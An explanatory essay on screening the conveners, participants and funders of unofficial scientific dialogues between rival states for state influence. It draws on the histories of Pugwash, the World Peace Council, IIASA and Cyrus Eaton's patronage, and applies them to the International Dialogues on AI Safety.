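# Screening the conveners, participants and funders of international scientific dialogues on dangerous technologies

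## What is screened, and against what

An unofficial scientific dialogue on a dangerous technology is a meeting at which scientists from rival states discuss something that threatens all of them, and speak for themselves rather than for their governments. Physicists began holding such meetings on nuclear weapons in 1957, biological weapons came onto the agenda later, and AI researchers have held their own since 2023. Each meeting has a convener (the person or body that sends the invitations, sets the agenda and controls the final statement), participants, and one or more funders. Screening means checking all three for state influence, before or during the dialogue, and acting on the result. State influence is a government's power over what a person or body says, reports or pays for, including mild forms such as the influence that comes with paying someone's salary.

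### Official, unofficial and in between

Diplomats sort talks between states into tracks. In Track I, governments talk to governments. In Track 1.5, officials take part in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts. In Track II, no officials take part. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), defines the tracks this way, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) uses nearly the same definitions. NTI's example of Track 1.5 is a dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and brought together serving and retired Chinese and American officials and think-tank experts. Its Track II example is its own meetings of US and Russian policy and cybersecurity experts on cyber threats to nuclear weapons. Talks can also change track. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as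 Track II and ended as Track I.

The border between Track 1.5 and Track II is less clear than the definitions suggest. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, allows a Track II participant to keep close professional contacts in government, as long as everyone understands that the participant speaks in a personal capacity. The steering committee of the AI report *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) meets the definition of Track 1.5 because it includes Lee Wan Sie of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency, alongside academics from China, Canada and the United States, all in their individual capacities.

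Track II also differs from a back channel, although USIP uses the terms loosely together and Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, has complained of the confusion. The journalist Norman Cousins was a courier for two governments when he carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963, whereas a Track II scientist is not supposed to carry messages for anyone. Screening matters most in Track II because a government involved in a meeting is not identified there, while officials at a Track 1.5 meeting openly represent theirs.

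### Pugwash and IDAIS

The Pugwash Conferences set the pattern for these dialogues. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) traces them to a manifesto signed by eleven scientists, including Einstein, which Bertrand Russell read out in London in July 1955. Two years later the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. That December a small international group, the Continuing Committee, took charge of venues, invitations and programmes. It chose participants largely by word-of-mouth recommendation and kept discussions off the record. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least once. Historians credit Pugwash with a part in the 1963 treaty that limited nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, though how large a part is disputed. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in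 1995.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the event with two partners, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop the event, then founded the Safe AI Forum to continue the series. The forum began within FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide also co-wrote the guide by Guest and colleagues, so some of its advice comes from a practitioner. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.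 The signatories of the London statement asked states to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents IDAIS as a Pugwash-style exchange across divides.

### Four harms and the check for each

Conveners screen to prevent four harms, and a check that works against one of them may do nothing about another.

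A government may steer the agenda or the final statement. Kraft and Sachse write that Moscow saw Pugwash as a resource for advancing its interests, and that the Western leadership knew this and tried to guard against it. The people who draw up the programme, draft the statement and fund the meeting are best placed to steer it, so screening should focus mainly on the convener and the funders. Canadian Government Executive gives a rule for funding: the convener should refuse any money that comes with conditions and be open about who is paying. However, if a statement needs everyone's consent, a single directed participant (someone who attends under instruction from a government or party, whether or not the others know it) can veto a sentence without having any other power over the meeting.

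Someone may also come to collect information, whether technical or personal, such as who disagrees with his own government or is short of money. Pugwash's leaders took this possibility seriously enough to do much of their business by word of mouth and keep sensitive matters off paper. For AI, Guest and colleagues worry about what they call capabilities diffusion, the spread of insights into how to build more powerful systems. They suggest prohibiting the sharing of technical specifics, choosing participants who are likely to comply, and perhaps leaving out researchers who work at the frontier. They also think the added risk is small, since a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it. Their proposals mostly limit what information is brought to the meeting, so they work regardless of who is listening.

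Confidentiality rules give less protection here than they seem to. Under the Chatham House rule, which both Pugwash and the AI guide favour, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule keeps remarks out of the newspapers, but it is unlikely to stop a delegate from giving a full account to a ministry that expects one.

A false assurance does its damage more slowly. A scientist tells foreign colleagues that his government is holding back from some weapon or reckless project, and they believe him and argue for restraint at home. He may be lying on instruction, or he may equally be sincere but uninformed, which no check of his employer or funding would reveal. The useful questions are how he knows, how much influence he has over the people who decide, and whether anyone can confirm the claim independently of him. Shortly before Pugwash met at Stowe, Vermont, in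 September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's long-serving secretary general, recalled that this "cast a deep shadow over the gathering." The episode shows how little the delegates' goodwill bound their government, though it does not prove that any Soviet delegate had misled anyone. Guest and colleagues make the related point that participants should understand the limits of one another's influence, or trust will suffer when an institution acts against what its scientist said.

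The remaining harm is loss of credibility at home, which can happen even if nobody was influenced. American critics called Pugwash a front organisation, one that claims to be independent while a government or party runs or finances it. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) cites a congressional staff analysis from 1961 among the attacks. The Johnson administration later kept its distance from Pugwash, fearing that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Material for such attacks is easy to find today. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) includes a photograph of Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice, on the day he and other experts met the city's Party Secretary. The meeting is not evidence that anyone influenced Hinton's views, but a hostile reader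 could use the photograph to suggest it.

To guard against this harm, screeners check what outsiders can see, such as whether the funders are published, the organisers are named and the guests don't all lean one way. Pugwash's senior Americans and Britons tried to bring Western scientists from across the political spectrum, including some with ties to the establishment. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped to set up Pugwash, applied the same test to himself and stepped back because he thought his profile might hurt the organisation.

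### A scale of state influence

"Close to the government" covers too much to be useful to a convener. The following steps run from the weakest hold to the strongest.

1. *Paid by a state institution.* Andrew Yao is a dean at Tsinghua, a Chinese public university, as the organisers' list of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, shows. Stuart Russell works at a public university too, in California. A salary of this kind is compatible with complete independence, and a forum that turned away everyone who drew one would have few academics left to invite.
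2. *Needs permission to travel or take part.* In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the advisory board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices, as Evangelista and colleagues recount. The ban covered contacts rather than travel, but the hold was of the same kind: the government could keep the scientist away from the table.
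3. *Must report back.* Czechoslovak authorities briefed their Pugwash scientists before conferences and debriefed them afterwards, and so did the Soviet and Chinese authorities.
4. *Instructed.* The Chinese government controlled its Pugwash delegation politically in order to pursue state interests, which broke the norm that scientists came as individuals. This is the directed participant in the full sense.
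5. *Covertly employed.* A hypothetical case will do: an intelligence officer who holds a real post in a physics department, gives a competent paper, and is there to see which of the other guests might be worth cultivating.

The stronger a state's influence over a person, the harder it is to find good evidence of it. A curriculum vitae quickly shows who pays the person's salary. A convener can often learn about permission and reporting duties by asking, or can assume them from the country's political system. Instruction is harder to establish, and covert employment is deliberately hidden. A convener who screens on paper alone will therefore learn mainly about the ties that matter least, and may be tempted to treat a state salary as a sign of instruction because the salary appears on the form.

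Nationality alone does not determine a participant's place on the scale either. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than Americans. They cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives central and municipal government funding and builds frontier models. They do not think Chinese participants should be excluded for that reason, but they think the connection may limit what a Chinese participant can say and should affect how others interpret it. American delegates to Pugwash also had state ties, and at times kept in close touch with the White House because it made them more interesting to the Soviets.

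### Closeness as a risk and as a channel

The central difficulty in screening is that the participant most exposed to a government's influence is often also the one best able to reach that government.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls a version of this the "paradox of state strength", and Kraft and Sachse apply it to Pugwash. Rotblat and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch were free to criticise London and Washington, but they were outsiders whom officials there viewed with suspicion. Their Soviet colleagues on the Continuing Committee, Aleksandr Topchiev and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, had far less freedom to dissent but had direct links to the Kremlin. The Soviet state had selected its delegates for political reliability. The Western leaders knew and accepted this, because that reliability gave them some insight into the Soviet government and possibly a way to get a message to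 it. Screening strict enough to exclude the Soviet state's influence would also have ended that access.

Practitioners' advice supports the same conclusion. USIP holds that both Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues do best when they have some connection to the formal policy process. In AI, Zheng Nanning briefed China's Politburo in April 2025 and that summer, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, warned of losing control over AI systems that improve themselves, according to the conference recap *Special Edition*. A dialogue that excluded people with that sort of access would lose the guests who could carry such a warning to top leaders. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang claims that many governments, including China's, have drawn on IDAIS statements when making policy. Zhang co-founded the series and FAR.AI published the remark,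 so it does not demonstrate that influence.

Influence through such a channel runs both ways. Clavarino, reviewing the history of Chinese participation in Pugwash, observes that "impact" there meant both the scientists' effect on governments and the regime's effect on the network. How much influence from a regime a convener should tolerate in order to reach governments depends on the purpose of the meeting. Guests who cannot speak freely add little to a meeting meant to work out whether a technical risk is real, and may distort the answer, while a meeting meant to let two governments learn what the other side's experts fear gains little from guests without access to officials. Conveners usually want both, so a simple rule of admission rarely suits them.

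### Responses short of exclusion

A convener who finds state influence has more options than refusing the person or the money. Each has a cost.

- A limited role. The person attends but does not chair, draft or sign. At one IDAIS meeting the scientists spent the first half on their statement and only then presented it to policy experts, former heads of state among them, who joined for the second half. Guests with political weight could hear and question the text without having written it. The cost is that people of standing may decline an invitation to be an audience.
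- A balance of delegations. In 1958 the Continuing Committee gave three seats each to the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. That was equal by country and two to one by alliance, which shows how much depends on the unit one counts. Guest and colleagues recommend adding third countries and people with varied views of the rival state, but note that of the ten countries producing the most AI research, only India is neither the United States, nor China, nor a clear American ally.
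- Disclosure. The convener publishes ties and funders and lets readers judge. Full lists of names can frighten off guests who face trouble at home, so the same guide suggests naming some attendees and stating openly that the list is partial. Outsiders then have to trust the convener about the rest.
- A narrower agenda. The meeting keeps to conceptual questions and leaves out technical specifics and military applications, so that an unreliable guest has less to carry away. Safety research and capabilities research overlap, however, and a discussion of how to make a particular kind of system safe may not get far if nobody can say how the system works.

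## Deciding who convenes the dialogue and where it meets

The convener makes most of the later screening decisions, so the choice of convener comes first. The convener can be a self-appointed committee of scientists, a group of national academies acting together, a permanent institute with national members, or a host tied to one government. These four models differ in who invites people, who sets the agenda and who approves the statement.

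| Convener | Who invites | Who controls agenda and statement | What a check should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-appointed committee | The members, mostly from people they know | The members, who answer to nobody outside | Who picked the members, who can replace them, and who pays their secretary? |
| National academies | Each academy picks its own delegation | The academies negotiate both, so each has a veto | Must the academy clear names and texts with its government? |
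| Permanent institute | The director, who hires the staff | A governing council sets the programme; researchers publish their own results | Who nominates the director and the council's chair, and where do the dues come from? |
| Host tied to one government | The host, or officials behind it | The host, who may arrive with a draft | Has the host ever published anything its government disliked? |

Conveners are usually a mixture of types. An academy looks more respectable than a group of friends, but it may be more exposed to its government. When Bertrand Russell asked the Soviet academician Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn to sign his manifesto in 1955, Skobel'tsyn's draft reply went to the Communist Party leadership for approval. Pugwash had a self-appointed committee, but it depended on Moscow for the Soviet names on its guest list. Two months before the first conference, the organisers were telegraphing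 the biochemist Aleksandr Oparin in Moscow to ask which Soviet scientists would come. Geoffrey Roberts describes both episodes, drawing on Russian archives, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*.

### How Pugwash got its convener

Rotblat credited Russell with starting Pugwash. Roberts gives at least as much credit to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate who had joined the Communist Party in 1942. Joliot-Curie lost his post as head of France's atomic energy commission in 1950, after telling a party congress that communist scientists would never help to make war on the Soviet Union. He presided over both the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which left-leaning scientists' unions had founded in London in 1946, and the World Peace Council, which was founded in 1950 and backed by Moscow.

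The Federation had been calling for an international conference of scientists since 1951. In January 1955 Eric Burhop wrote to a hundred scientists on its behalf to propose one. Many liked the idea, but Burhop recalled that the organisers could not find a sponsor "of sufficient eminence, influence and impartiality".

Russell could pass that test. He was a firm anti-communist who in the late 1940s had favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear energy. He wanted a short statement from a few famous scientists and thought a conference would be slow and quarrelsome, but Joliot-Curie wanted one. After Burhop visited Russell to discuss the text, the draft of 5 April 1955 opened with a call for scientists to "assemble in conference". The communist side had added this call, which led to Pugwash, to what became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto.

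The evidence of state influence here is mixed. Joliot-Curie did consult Moscow indirectly. Worried that Russell's corrections had made the text pacifist, he asked the Soviet writer Ilya Ehrenburg whether to break off the talks. Ehrenburg asked the party for instructions, and the party wanted to know what Russell was up to. But Joliot-Curie had wanted a conference for years, and he did not always follow Moscow's instructions. In January 1955 he told a World Peace Council meeting in Vienna that nuclear war could destroy all human life. That view had just fallen out of favour in Moscow, which instructed its representatives to make him retract. According to Ehrenburg, he was ready to resign rather than do so, and that summer he repeated the point to an assembly in Helsinki. A check of his memberships would have ruled him out, but asking how he had behaved under pressure would have given a better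 picture of him. His consultation with Ehrenburg would still have been a fair reason not to give him sole control of the text.

Russell's own safeguard was the mix of signatories, who he said should have "no common political complexion". The physicist Max Born and the chemist Otto Hahn restricted a parallel text, the Mainau Declaration, to non-communist Western scholars. *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013) recounts that Born attributed this restriction to advice from Leopold Infeld, a Polish physicist and a vice-president of the World Peace Council. The restriction protected the declaration from the charge of being a communist front, but it also made the declaration a poor basis for inviting Soviet scientists to a meeting.

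### Precautions, and one concealment

Russell, Rotblat, Burhop and the physicist Cecil Powell did the organising. Burhop and Powell were prominent in the Federation, and the group was careful about how this would look. Rotblat would not accept even £500 from the Federation, because he thought any mention of it would keep the Americans away. Burhop, worried about his own left-wing profile, travelled to the first conference as technical support and left his name off its statement. Kraft and Sachse note in their introduction that Pugwash's leaders were also wary of the word "peace", which Western audiences associated with Soviet propaganda.

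They also hid the Federation's part in the work. Burhop, who did much of the organising and reported on it to Joliot-Curie, wrote in 1956 that nothing about the planned meeting would indicate that any organisation had helped to call it. After the conference, Eugene Rabinowitch published an account that named several organisations but not the Federation, and Burhop wondered how far the Federation's friends were "justified in belittling" its role. He still accepted that publicity beforehand would have made it hard to get Americans to come.

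This episode is awkward for anyone who takes Pugwash as a model. An undisclosed organiser is one of the marks of a front organisation, and Pugwash hid its organiser to avoid looking like one. In its defence, the Federation paid nothing and the invitations went out in Russell's name, so the Federation gave up much of its control as well as the credit. But the American guests could not weigh that for themselves. Naming the Federation and stating the limits of its role would have been more honest, though it might well have kept the Americans away.

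The Continuing Committee, formed in London in December 1957, made the arrangement more open. In a letter to colleagues, the committee said that the 1958 conference in Austria had elected it, and enclosed the list of participants as evidence of political and national balance (Pugwash Continuing Committee, 1959). The organisers had invited the electors, so the vote did little to make the committee answerable to outsiders. According to Physics Today's *Pugwash 1962*, the committee reported in 1962 to a much larger conference in London, which was meant to guide its policies. People who had also attended that year's small meeting in Cambridge unanimously found the Cambridge meeting more useful.

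The three Soviet members were Skobel'tsyn, Aleksandr Topchiev and Fedorov. Topchiev was chief scientific secretary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and headed its working group that became the Soviet Pugwash Committee, so he helped run Pugwash while leading its national group in Moscow. The Soviet state openly had a foothold on the committee, and six of the nine members came from elsewhere. Its influence was therefore easier to allow for than that of an organiser whose role was undisclosed.

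### The World Peace Council and the questions that tell it apart

On the surface, the World Peace Council looked rather like Pugwash. Eminent scientists spoke for it, it campaigned against nuclear weapons, and it worked hard to broaden its membership. After its Helsinki assembly of 1955, Soviet analysts classified the new council's members from outside the communist states. They counted 84 communists, 79 communist sympathisers and progressives, 23 socialists or socialist sympathisers, and 98 representatives of "bourgeois" parties, so about a third of these members came from parties unsympathetic to communism.

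Moscow controlled the council despite its broad membership. The Soviet Peace Committee, one of the council's national sections, passed on Moscow's advice and substantial funding and supplied staff for the headquarters. Before each meeting of the movement's leadership, the Soviet Communist Party told Ehrenburg and the novelist Aleksandr Fadeev what line to take. The council's forerunner cut ties with the Yugoslav peace committee when Stalin broke with Tito. Roberts warns against assuming that the council merely carried out Moscow's orders, since the party's directives often followed Ehrenburg's and Fadeev's own recommendations, which came from talks with Joliot-Curie and others. Even so, a broad membership is weak evidence that an organization is independent when one government pays for its office.

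Historians disagree about how independent the Federation was. Patrick Petitjean argues that it became the scientists' branch of the peace movement after 1948, while Roberts thinks it kept its own agenda. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) calls these Soviet efforts well documented but their impact on Western policy far from clear.

Some questions separate the two bodies better than a membership list does:

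- *Who pays the permanent staff, and could the work go on for a year without that payer?* The council's dependence on Moscow would have been hard to explain away.
- *Who can remove the organisers?* If the answer is nobody, outsiders have only the organisers' reputations to go on. That was roughly Pugwash's position in 1957.
- *Who drafts the statement, and who can block it?* A convener should be able to show a draft that changed during a meeting.
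- *Has the convener ever defied the government in question?* One refusal isn't decisive. The council itself split over the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet side failed to get a resolution of support.
- *Who chooses the guests from the other side?* If a ministry or academy sends a list, the convener should find out whether it can turn down a name or ask for someone else.
- *Who worked on this meeting without appearing on the invitation?* Pugwash would have done badly here in 1957.

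The answers are more useful when someone outside the convening body can confirm them, for example by checking its accounts or asking a former participant who left on bad terms.

### The venue: Moscow, 1960

The choice of venue also screens people, because the host government controls the border and some guests will refuse to be seen in certain capitals. Newspapers draw conclusions from the location too. Pugwash's organisers first planned to meet in India, which belonged to neither bloc, in January 1957, around the Indian Science Congress. Powell had discussed nuclear issues with Prime Minister Nehru. The plan failed because they could not raise the £8,000 it needed and the Suez and Hungarian crises had made travel difficult. They then accepted Cyrus Eaton's offer of his lodge in Nova Scotia.

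After five conferences in Canada and Austria, Soviet scientists offered to host the sixth. The committee's three American members explained the choice of Moscow as a matter of fairness in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists reprinted in its newsletter, *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960). They wrote that all the earlier meetings had been "in the countries of the West" and that they hoped to reciprocate by inviting everyone to the United States next. They counted Austria as Western although it was officially neutral, so a venue that one side considers neutral may not seem neutral to the other.

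Eaton had also told the press that the committee chose Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The three Americans replied that the committee had never explored an American venue. The historian Sachse observes that the strongest reaction to Eaton's remark came from these three, not the US government. If a committee does not publish its reasons for choosing a venue, somebody else will supply them, and Eaton's explanation made the conference look like a protest against American policy.

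The date caused more trouble than the place. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117422* (2014) summarises a letter from late August 1960 in which Rotblat, back from the United States, explained to Russell why the committee had postponed the Moscow conference. Some of the Americans they most wanted held prominent positions, among them Jerome Wiesner, the chief scientific adviser to John F. Kennedy, then running for president. If they went to Moscow during the campaign, Rotblat wrote, the other side would probably use it "as a strong electioneering weapon" against the Democrats. He thought the postponement almost inevitable, but he had to apologise to all the European participants, feared that Pugwash had lost "a lot of goodwill", and doubted that many of those who had accepted would come next time.

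The conference opened in late November, after the election, and ran into December. *Four Professors Go to Parley In U.S.S.R* (Woodroe, 1960), a report in Harvard's student newspaper, described it as privately sponsored. The economist Thomas Schelling told the paper to expect a "candid, rather private affair".

Going ahead on time without Wiesner and others like him would have protected Kennedy's campaign just as well, but the meeting would have lost the Americans closest to power. Postponing it kept them but disadvantaged the Europeans. The Soviet side, which had offered the venue, did not insist on the original date, and the committee moved the conference to suit an American election. A convener who meets in a rival's capital should settle in advance which decisions stay with the committee, starting with the date, the guest list and the statement.

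### An institute near Vienna

In a permanent institute, the question of control comes up every time members pay their dues. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened near Vienna in 1972 so that scientists from East and West could use computers to study shared problems such as energy, food and pollution. A US embassy cable of April 1986, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *(International Institute for Applied System Analysis) IIASA* file, covers much of its history. IIASA was formally a non-governmental association of national organisations, initially from twelve countries, with the National Academy of Sciences as the American member. But its founders understood from the start that governments would pay the dues through these bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union each owed a quarter of the total. The National Science Foundation, a US government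 agency, provided $1 million for dues in 1973 and $2.2 million in 1979.

To ease American worries about influence, the two governments also agreed privately that the director would be an American and the chairman of the governing council a Soviet citizen. Neither this agreement nor the source of the money appeared in the charter.

The bargain did not keep American support, and the American half of it lapsed from 1981 to 1983, when the director was a Canadian whom the National Academy had nominated. On 7 October 1981 the director of the National Science Foundation told the Secretary of State that the foundation would stop paying for the academy's membership after 1982 because of "budget stringencies and other priorities". The memo, released as *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981), acknowledges an earlier classified memorandum about withdrawal, sent by a "Dr. Allen", evidently Richard Allen,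 the national security adviser. So the White House had taken up the question before the foundation gave its budgetary reason. The National Security Council's *Reply to Chancellor Kreisky on U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1982) records that President Reagan signed a letter to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, the following March, confirming the decision.

The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote in a newspaper column that the first explanation she heard for the withdrawal was that IIASA was sheltering Soviet spies and letting American technical secrets leak to the East. Meadows, who was defending the institute, called the charge laughable. The embassy attributed the withdrawal to tight budgets, disillusion with détente, uneven research, and concern that technology was flowing one way. By 1986 it judged that there was less potential for illicit transfer, because IIASA now controlled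 access to American data banks and its computers were too old to be worth the effort.

None of this settles whether anyone on the staff worked for Soviet intelligence. The two suspicions call for different remedies. Controls on data and machines limit a leak whoever is responsible, but a suspected intelligence officer is a matter for the director who employs him. Withdrawing the American dues applied neither remedy, since the institute stayed open with its Soviet members. It also risked increasing Soviet influence. If the American quarter of the dues had gone unpaid, the Soviet share would have risen from a quarter to a third.

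The National Academy left IIASA in 1982, and so did the British member. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*, a private learned society took over the American seat the next year and raised money for it. The society kept American scientists in the institute but could not raise the full dues, and for a while IIASA's survival was in doubt. In 1984, after an appeal from Austria, the US government allowed its agencies to pay for individual projects on their scientific merits.

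That year a new American director, Tom Lee, took over and began trying to raise a quarter of the budget from outside projects. He made quick progress, but he and his colleagues told the embassy that other donors would remain wary until the US government restored some general funding. They hoped for $500,000 a year for three years, far less than the full American dues of about $2 million, and valued the money largely as a sign of US approval.

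A later president reversed the policy after a review. He found that IIASA merited support and that the intelligence agencies saw no security concerns "at present", according to the memorandum published as the CIA's *U.S. Participation in the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*. A grant record on Grantome dates the decision to December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall opened. Full government funding resumed in 1992, and the National Academies took back the American seat in 2003.

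## A funder everyone could see: Cyrus Eaton and Pugwash

Cyrus Eaton openly funded Pugwash with his own money and was glad to talk to reporters about it. He was a Cleveland industrialist with interests in coal, iron, steel and the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway. Five years after his first offer, the three American members of the Continuing Committee disowned him in the newspapers. Disclosure is the usual remedy for a doubtful funder, but it didn't help here because everybody already knew about his funding.

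### Two offers, each tied to a place

On 13 July 1955, a few days after Russell launched his manifesto, Eaton wrote offering to pay for the conference it called for if the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash, his home village. The Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer on condition that they meet in Monte Carlo. Russell and his colleagues turned both men down, hoping to find sponsors who would set no conditions and to meet in New Delhi (Sachse 2020, *Patronage Impossible*).

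Such sponsors were hard to find. Appeals to wealthy people in several countries brought small contributions and refusals, according to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019), which draws on research funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. When the plan for New Delhi failed, the organisers went back to Eaton and accepted his offer, including the use of his lodge. Russell and Rotblat added their own condition, that the conference stay strictly separate from Eaton's other activities.

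A rule against taking money with conditions would have stopped the organizers from accepting Eaton's, and there might then have been no conference. Topchiev later said that without Eaton there would have been no meetings, and Sachse thinks he was right. Eaton's condition, that they meet at his lodge on the Nova Scotian coast, also looked mild because it gave him no say over the agenda.

However, it did link the conferences to his name. Eaton had been holding retreats at the lodge since the summer of 1955 for academics, diplomats and college presidents, and people called those Pugwash conferences too. The committee made the confusion worse by calling its 1958 meeting in Austria the "Third Pugwash Conference". Rabinowitch and the other Americans asked repeatedly for a new name. In 1962 the committee settled on Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs and let each national group shorten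 it as it liked, and everyone still called them Pugwash.

### Forty-two per cent of what?

Eaton's contribution varied a great deal from one conference to the next.

| Conference | Eaton's money | Eaton's office |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, July 1957 | All costs | Ran the secretariat |
| Lac Beauport, Quebec, spring 1958 | All costs | Ran the secretariat |
| Kitzbühel and Vienna, September 1958 | $10,000 towards American travel | Ran the back office at his expense |
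| Baden, near Vienna, summer 1959 | None | Helped with the papers only |
| Pugwash, August 1959 | All costs | Ran the secretariat |
| Moscow, November–December 1960 | None | None |

Austrian public money made the third Pugwash conference possible, but the Americans had to raise their own travel costs. About a dozen sponsors gave a total of $24,000, of which $10,000, or about 42%, came from Eaton.

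A convener who looked only at that percentage could easily misjudge Eaton's part in the conference. The figure overstates his share of the whole, because the Austrians paid for much of the rest, but it also leaves out his support for the back office. It doesn't show which delegation his withdrawal would have hurt. If Eaton had pulled out at the last minute, the Americans would have lost two-fifths of their travel money while the Soviet delegation came as planned, and the committee cared a great deal about the balance between those two delegations.

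Screeners also have to check a funder's share of the costs separately from the conditions attached to the money. In 1957 Eaton paid for everything and set one condition, that the meeting be held in Pugwash. By the scientists' account, he did not try to influence the programme. A smaller gift that came with a demand about the guest list would have been worse.

Staff need separate screening. Eaton's assistant, Betty Royon, ran the secretariat with her own typists. At Lac Beauport, she and Patricia Lindop, a young British radiobiologist, worked through nearly 1,000 pages at night so that participants had a record of each day's discussion the next morning. Royon's office compiled the official proceedings and posted them to heads of government. It also sent 35,000 scientists a questionnaire about what Pugwash should do next. Anyone who writes up the discussions and keeps the address list can influence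 an organisation without giving it money. In May 1960, Russell's wife, Edith, complained to Rotblat that the introduction to one volume of proceedings, prepared in Eaton's office, described Eaton as the founder of the movement.

Eaton got no less publicity as his share of the funding shrank. In Vienna, his money covered less than half of one delegation's travel, but he insisted on giving one of the closing speeches in the ceremonial hall of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, on a programme with Russell and the president of Austria. Rabinowitch complained afterwards that Eaton had stolen the show.

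The other gifts for American travel were each $5,000 or less, and Sachse notes that some cannot be clearly attributed. So the committee knew more about the donor who worried it than about any of the others.

### The capitalist friend of Khrushchev

Rabinowitch was already complaining about Eaton's "drum beating" in the press in November 1957. By the following May, newspapers were describing Eaton as a millionaire who had sponsored two conferences of nuclear scientists and was preparing a third. Members of the committee feared that they looked like "Eaton's puppets".

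That month Eaton went on national television and compared the FBI and other investigating agencies unfavourably with the Gestapo. The chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities announced a subpoena, but it never arrived, and most of the press took Eaton's side. Americans were more tolerant of his views on civil liberties than of his views on the Soviet Union.

Eaton's dealings with Khrushchev did more damage. He sent Khrushchev the proceedings of the Lac Beauport conference, received a warm reply and within days issued a public statement about the reply. The statement discussed the conference, although the committee had decided not to publish any documents from it. This was the closest Eaton came to taking over the convener's job, because a convener can keep a meeting private only if its funder also keeps quiet. That September he and his wife, Anne, visited Khrushchev in Moscow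 and then travelled straight on to Kitzbühel.

In May 1960 the Soviet news agency announced that Eaton had won the Lenin Peace Prize. Later that month a summit of the nuclear powers collapsed in Paris, and Khrushchev publicly insulted President Eisenhower. The next day Khrushchev kept his plane waiting at Orly airport for the Eatons' delayed flight, gave Anne a bouquet and chatted with the couple for twenty minutes in front of the cameras.

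Eaton received the prize in Pugwash at the start of July, before a crowd of about 5,000. In his speech he spoke of more than twenty conferences held under the Pugwash name, a total that included the scientists' five. Skobel'tsyn, a member of the committee, had come from Moscow to speak at the ceremony, and by doing so he helped Eaton mix up the two series.

Sachse describes no Soviet salary, orders or duty to report in Eaton's case, although she calls the prize a reward for diplomatic missions on Khrushchev's behalf. Eaton had admired Russia since his youth, and he told television viewers that the Russians would come to want American homes and cars. The US government trusted him enough to issue him a passport and to build a secret nuclear bunker under a hotel that his railway owned. Khrushchev hoped that having an American capitalist as sponsor would dispel the suspicion that Pugwash was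 a communist front. A volunteer like Eaton is hard to screen for, because no government has to pay or instruct him. A check of his finances would have cleared him, but he damaged Pugwash's credibility in the United States.

### How the committee pushed him out

The committee first looked for other donors. It raised more than half of the American travel money for Kitzbühel from them, and it held the Baden conference without Eaton's money. But Rotblat thought Baden less effective than the earlier meetings, probably for lack of proper organisation. Money was also short. Within weeks the scientists returned to Eaton's lodge for a conference on biological and chemical weapons, and Royon's staff went back to work.

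By the time the committee met in June 1960, Eaton had won his prize. Topchiev, who was organising the Moscow conference, said it was impossible not to invite him. Powell wanted to avoid "any formal break", and the committee feared Eaton more as an enemy in the press than as a friend. It decided instead to remove Royon as secretary. Most of the pressure came from the American and British members. The Soviet members had nothing against her but went along with the majority.

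Royon's replacement was to be Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet delegation's translator, whom Sachse identifies as a KGB man. The Western members made this change to protect their reputations at home. They would have kept Royon, an American businessman's assistant, if they had been screening against information-gathering. The conference was in Moscow, however, so the hosts would have controlled the secretariat in practice whoever held the title. Sachse also writes that the Americans were less afraid of KGB observers than of being accused of communist sympathies.

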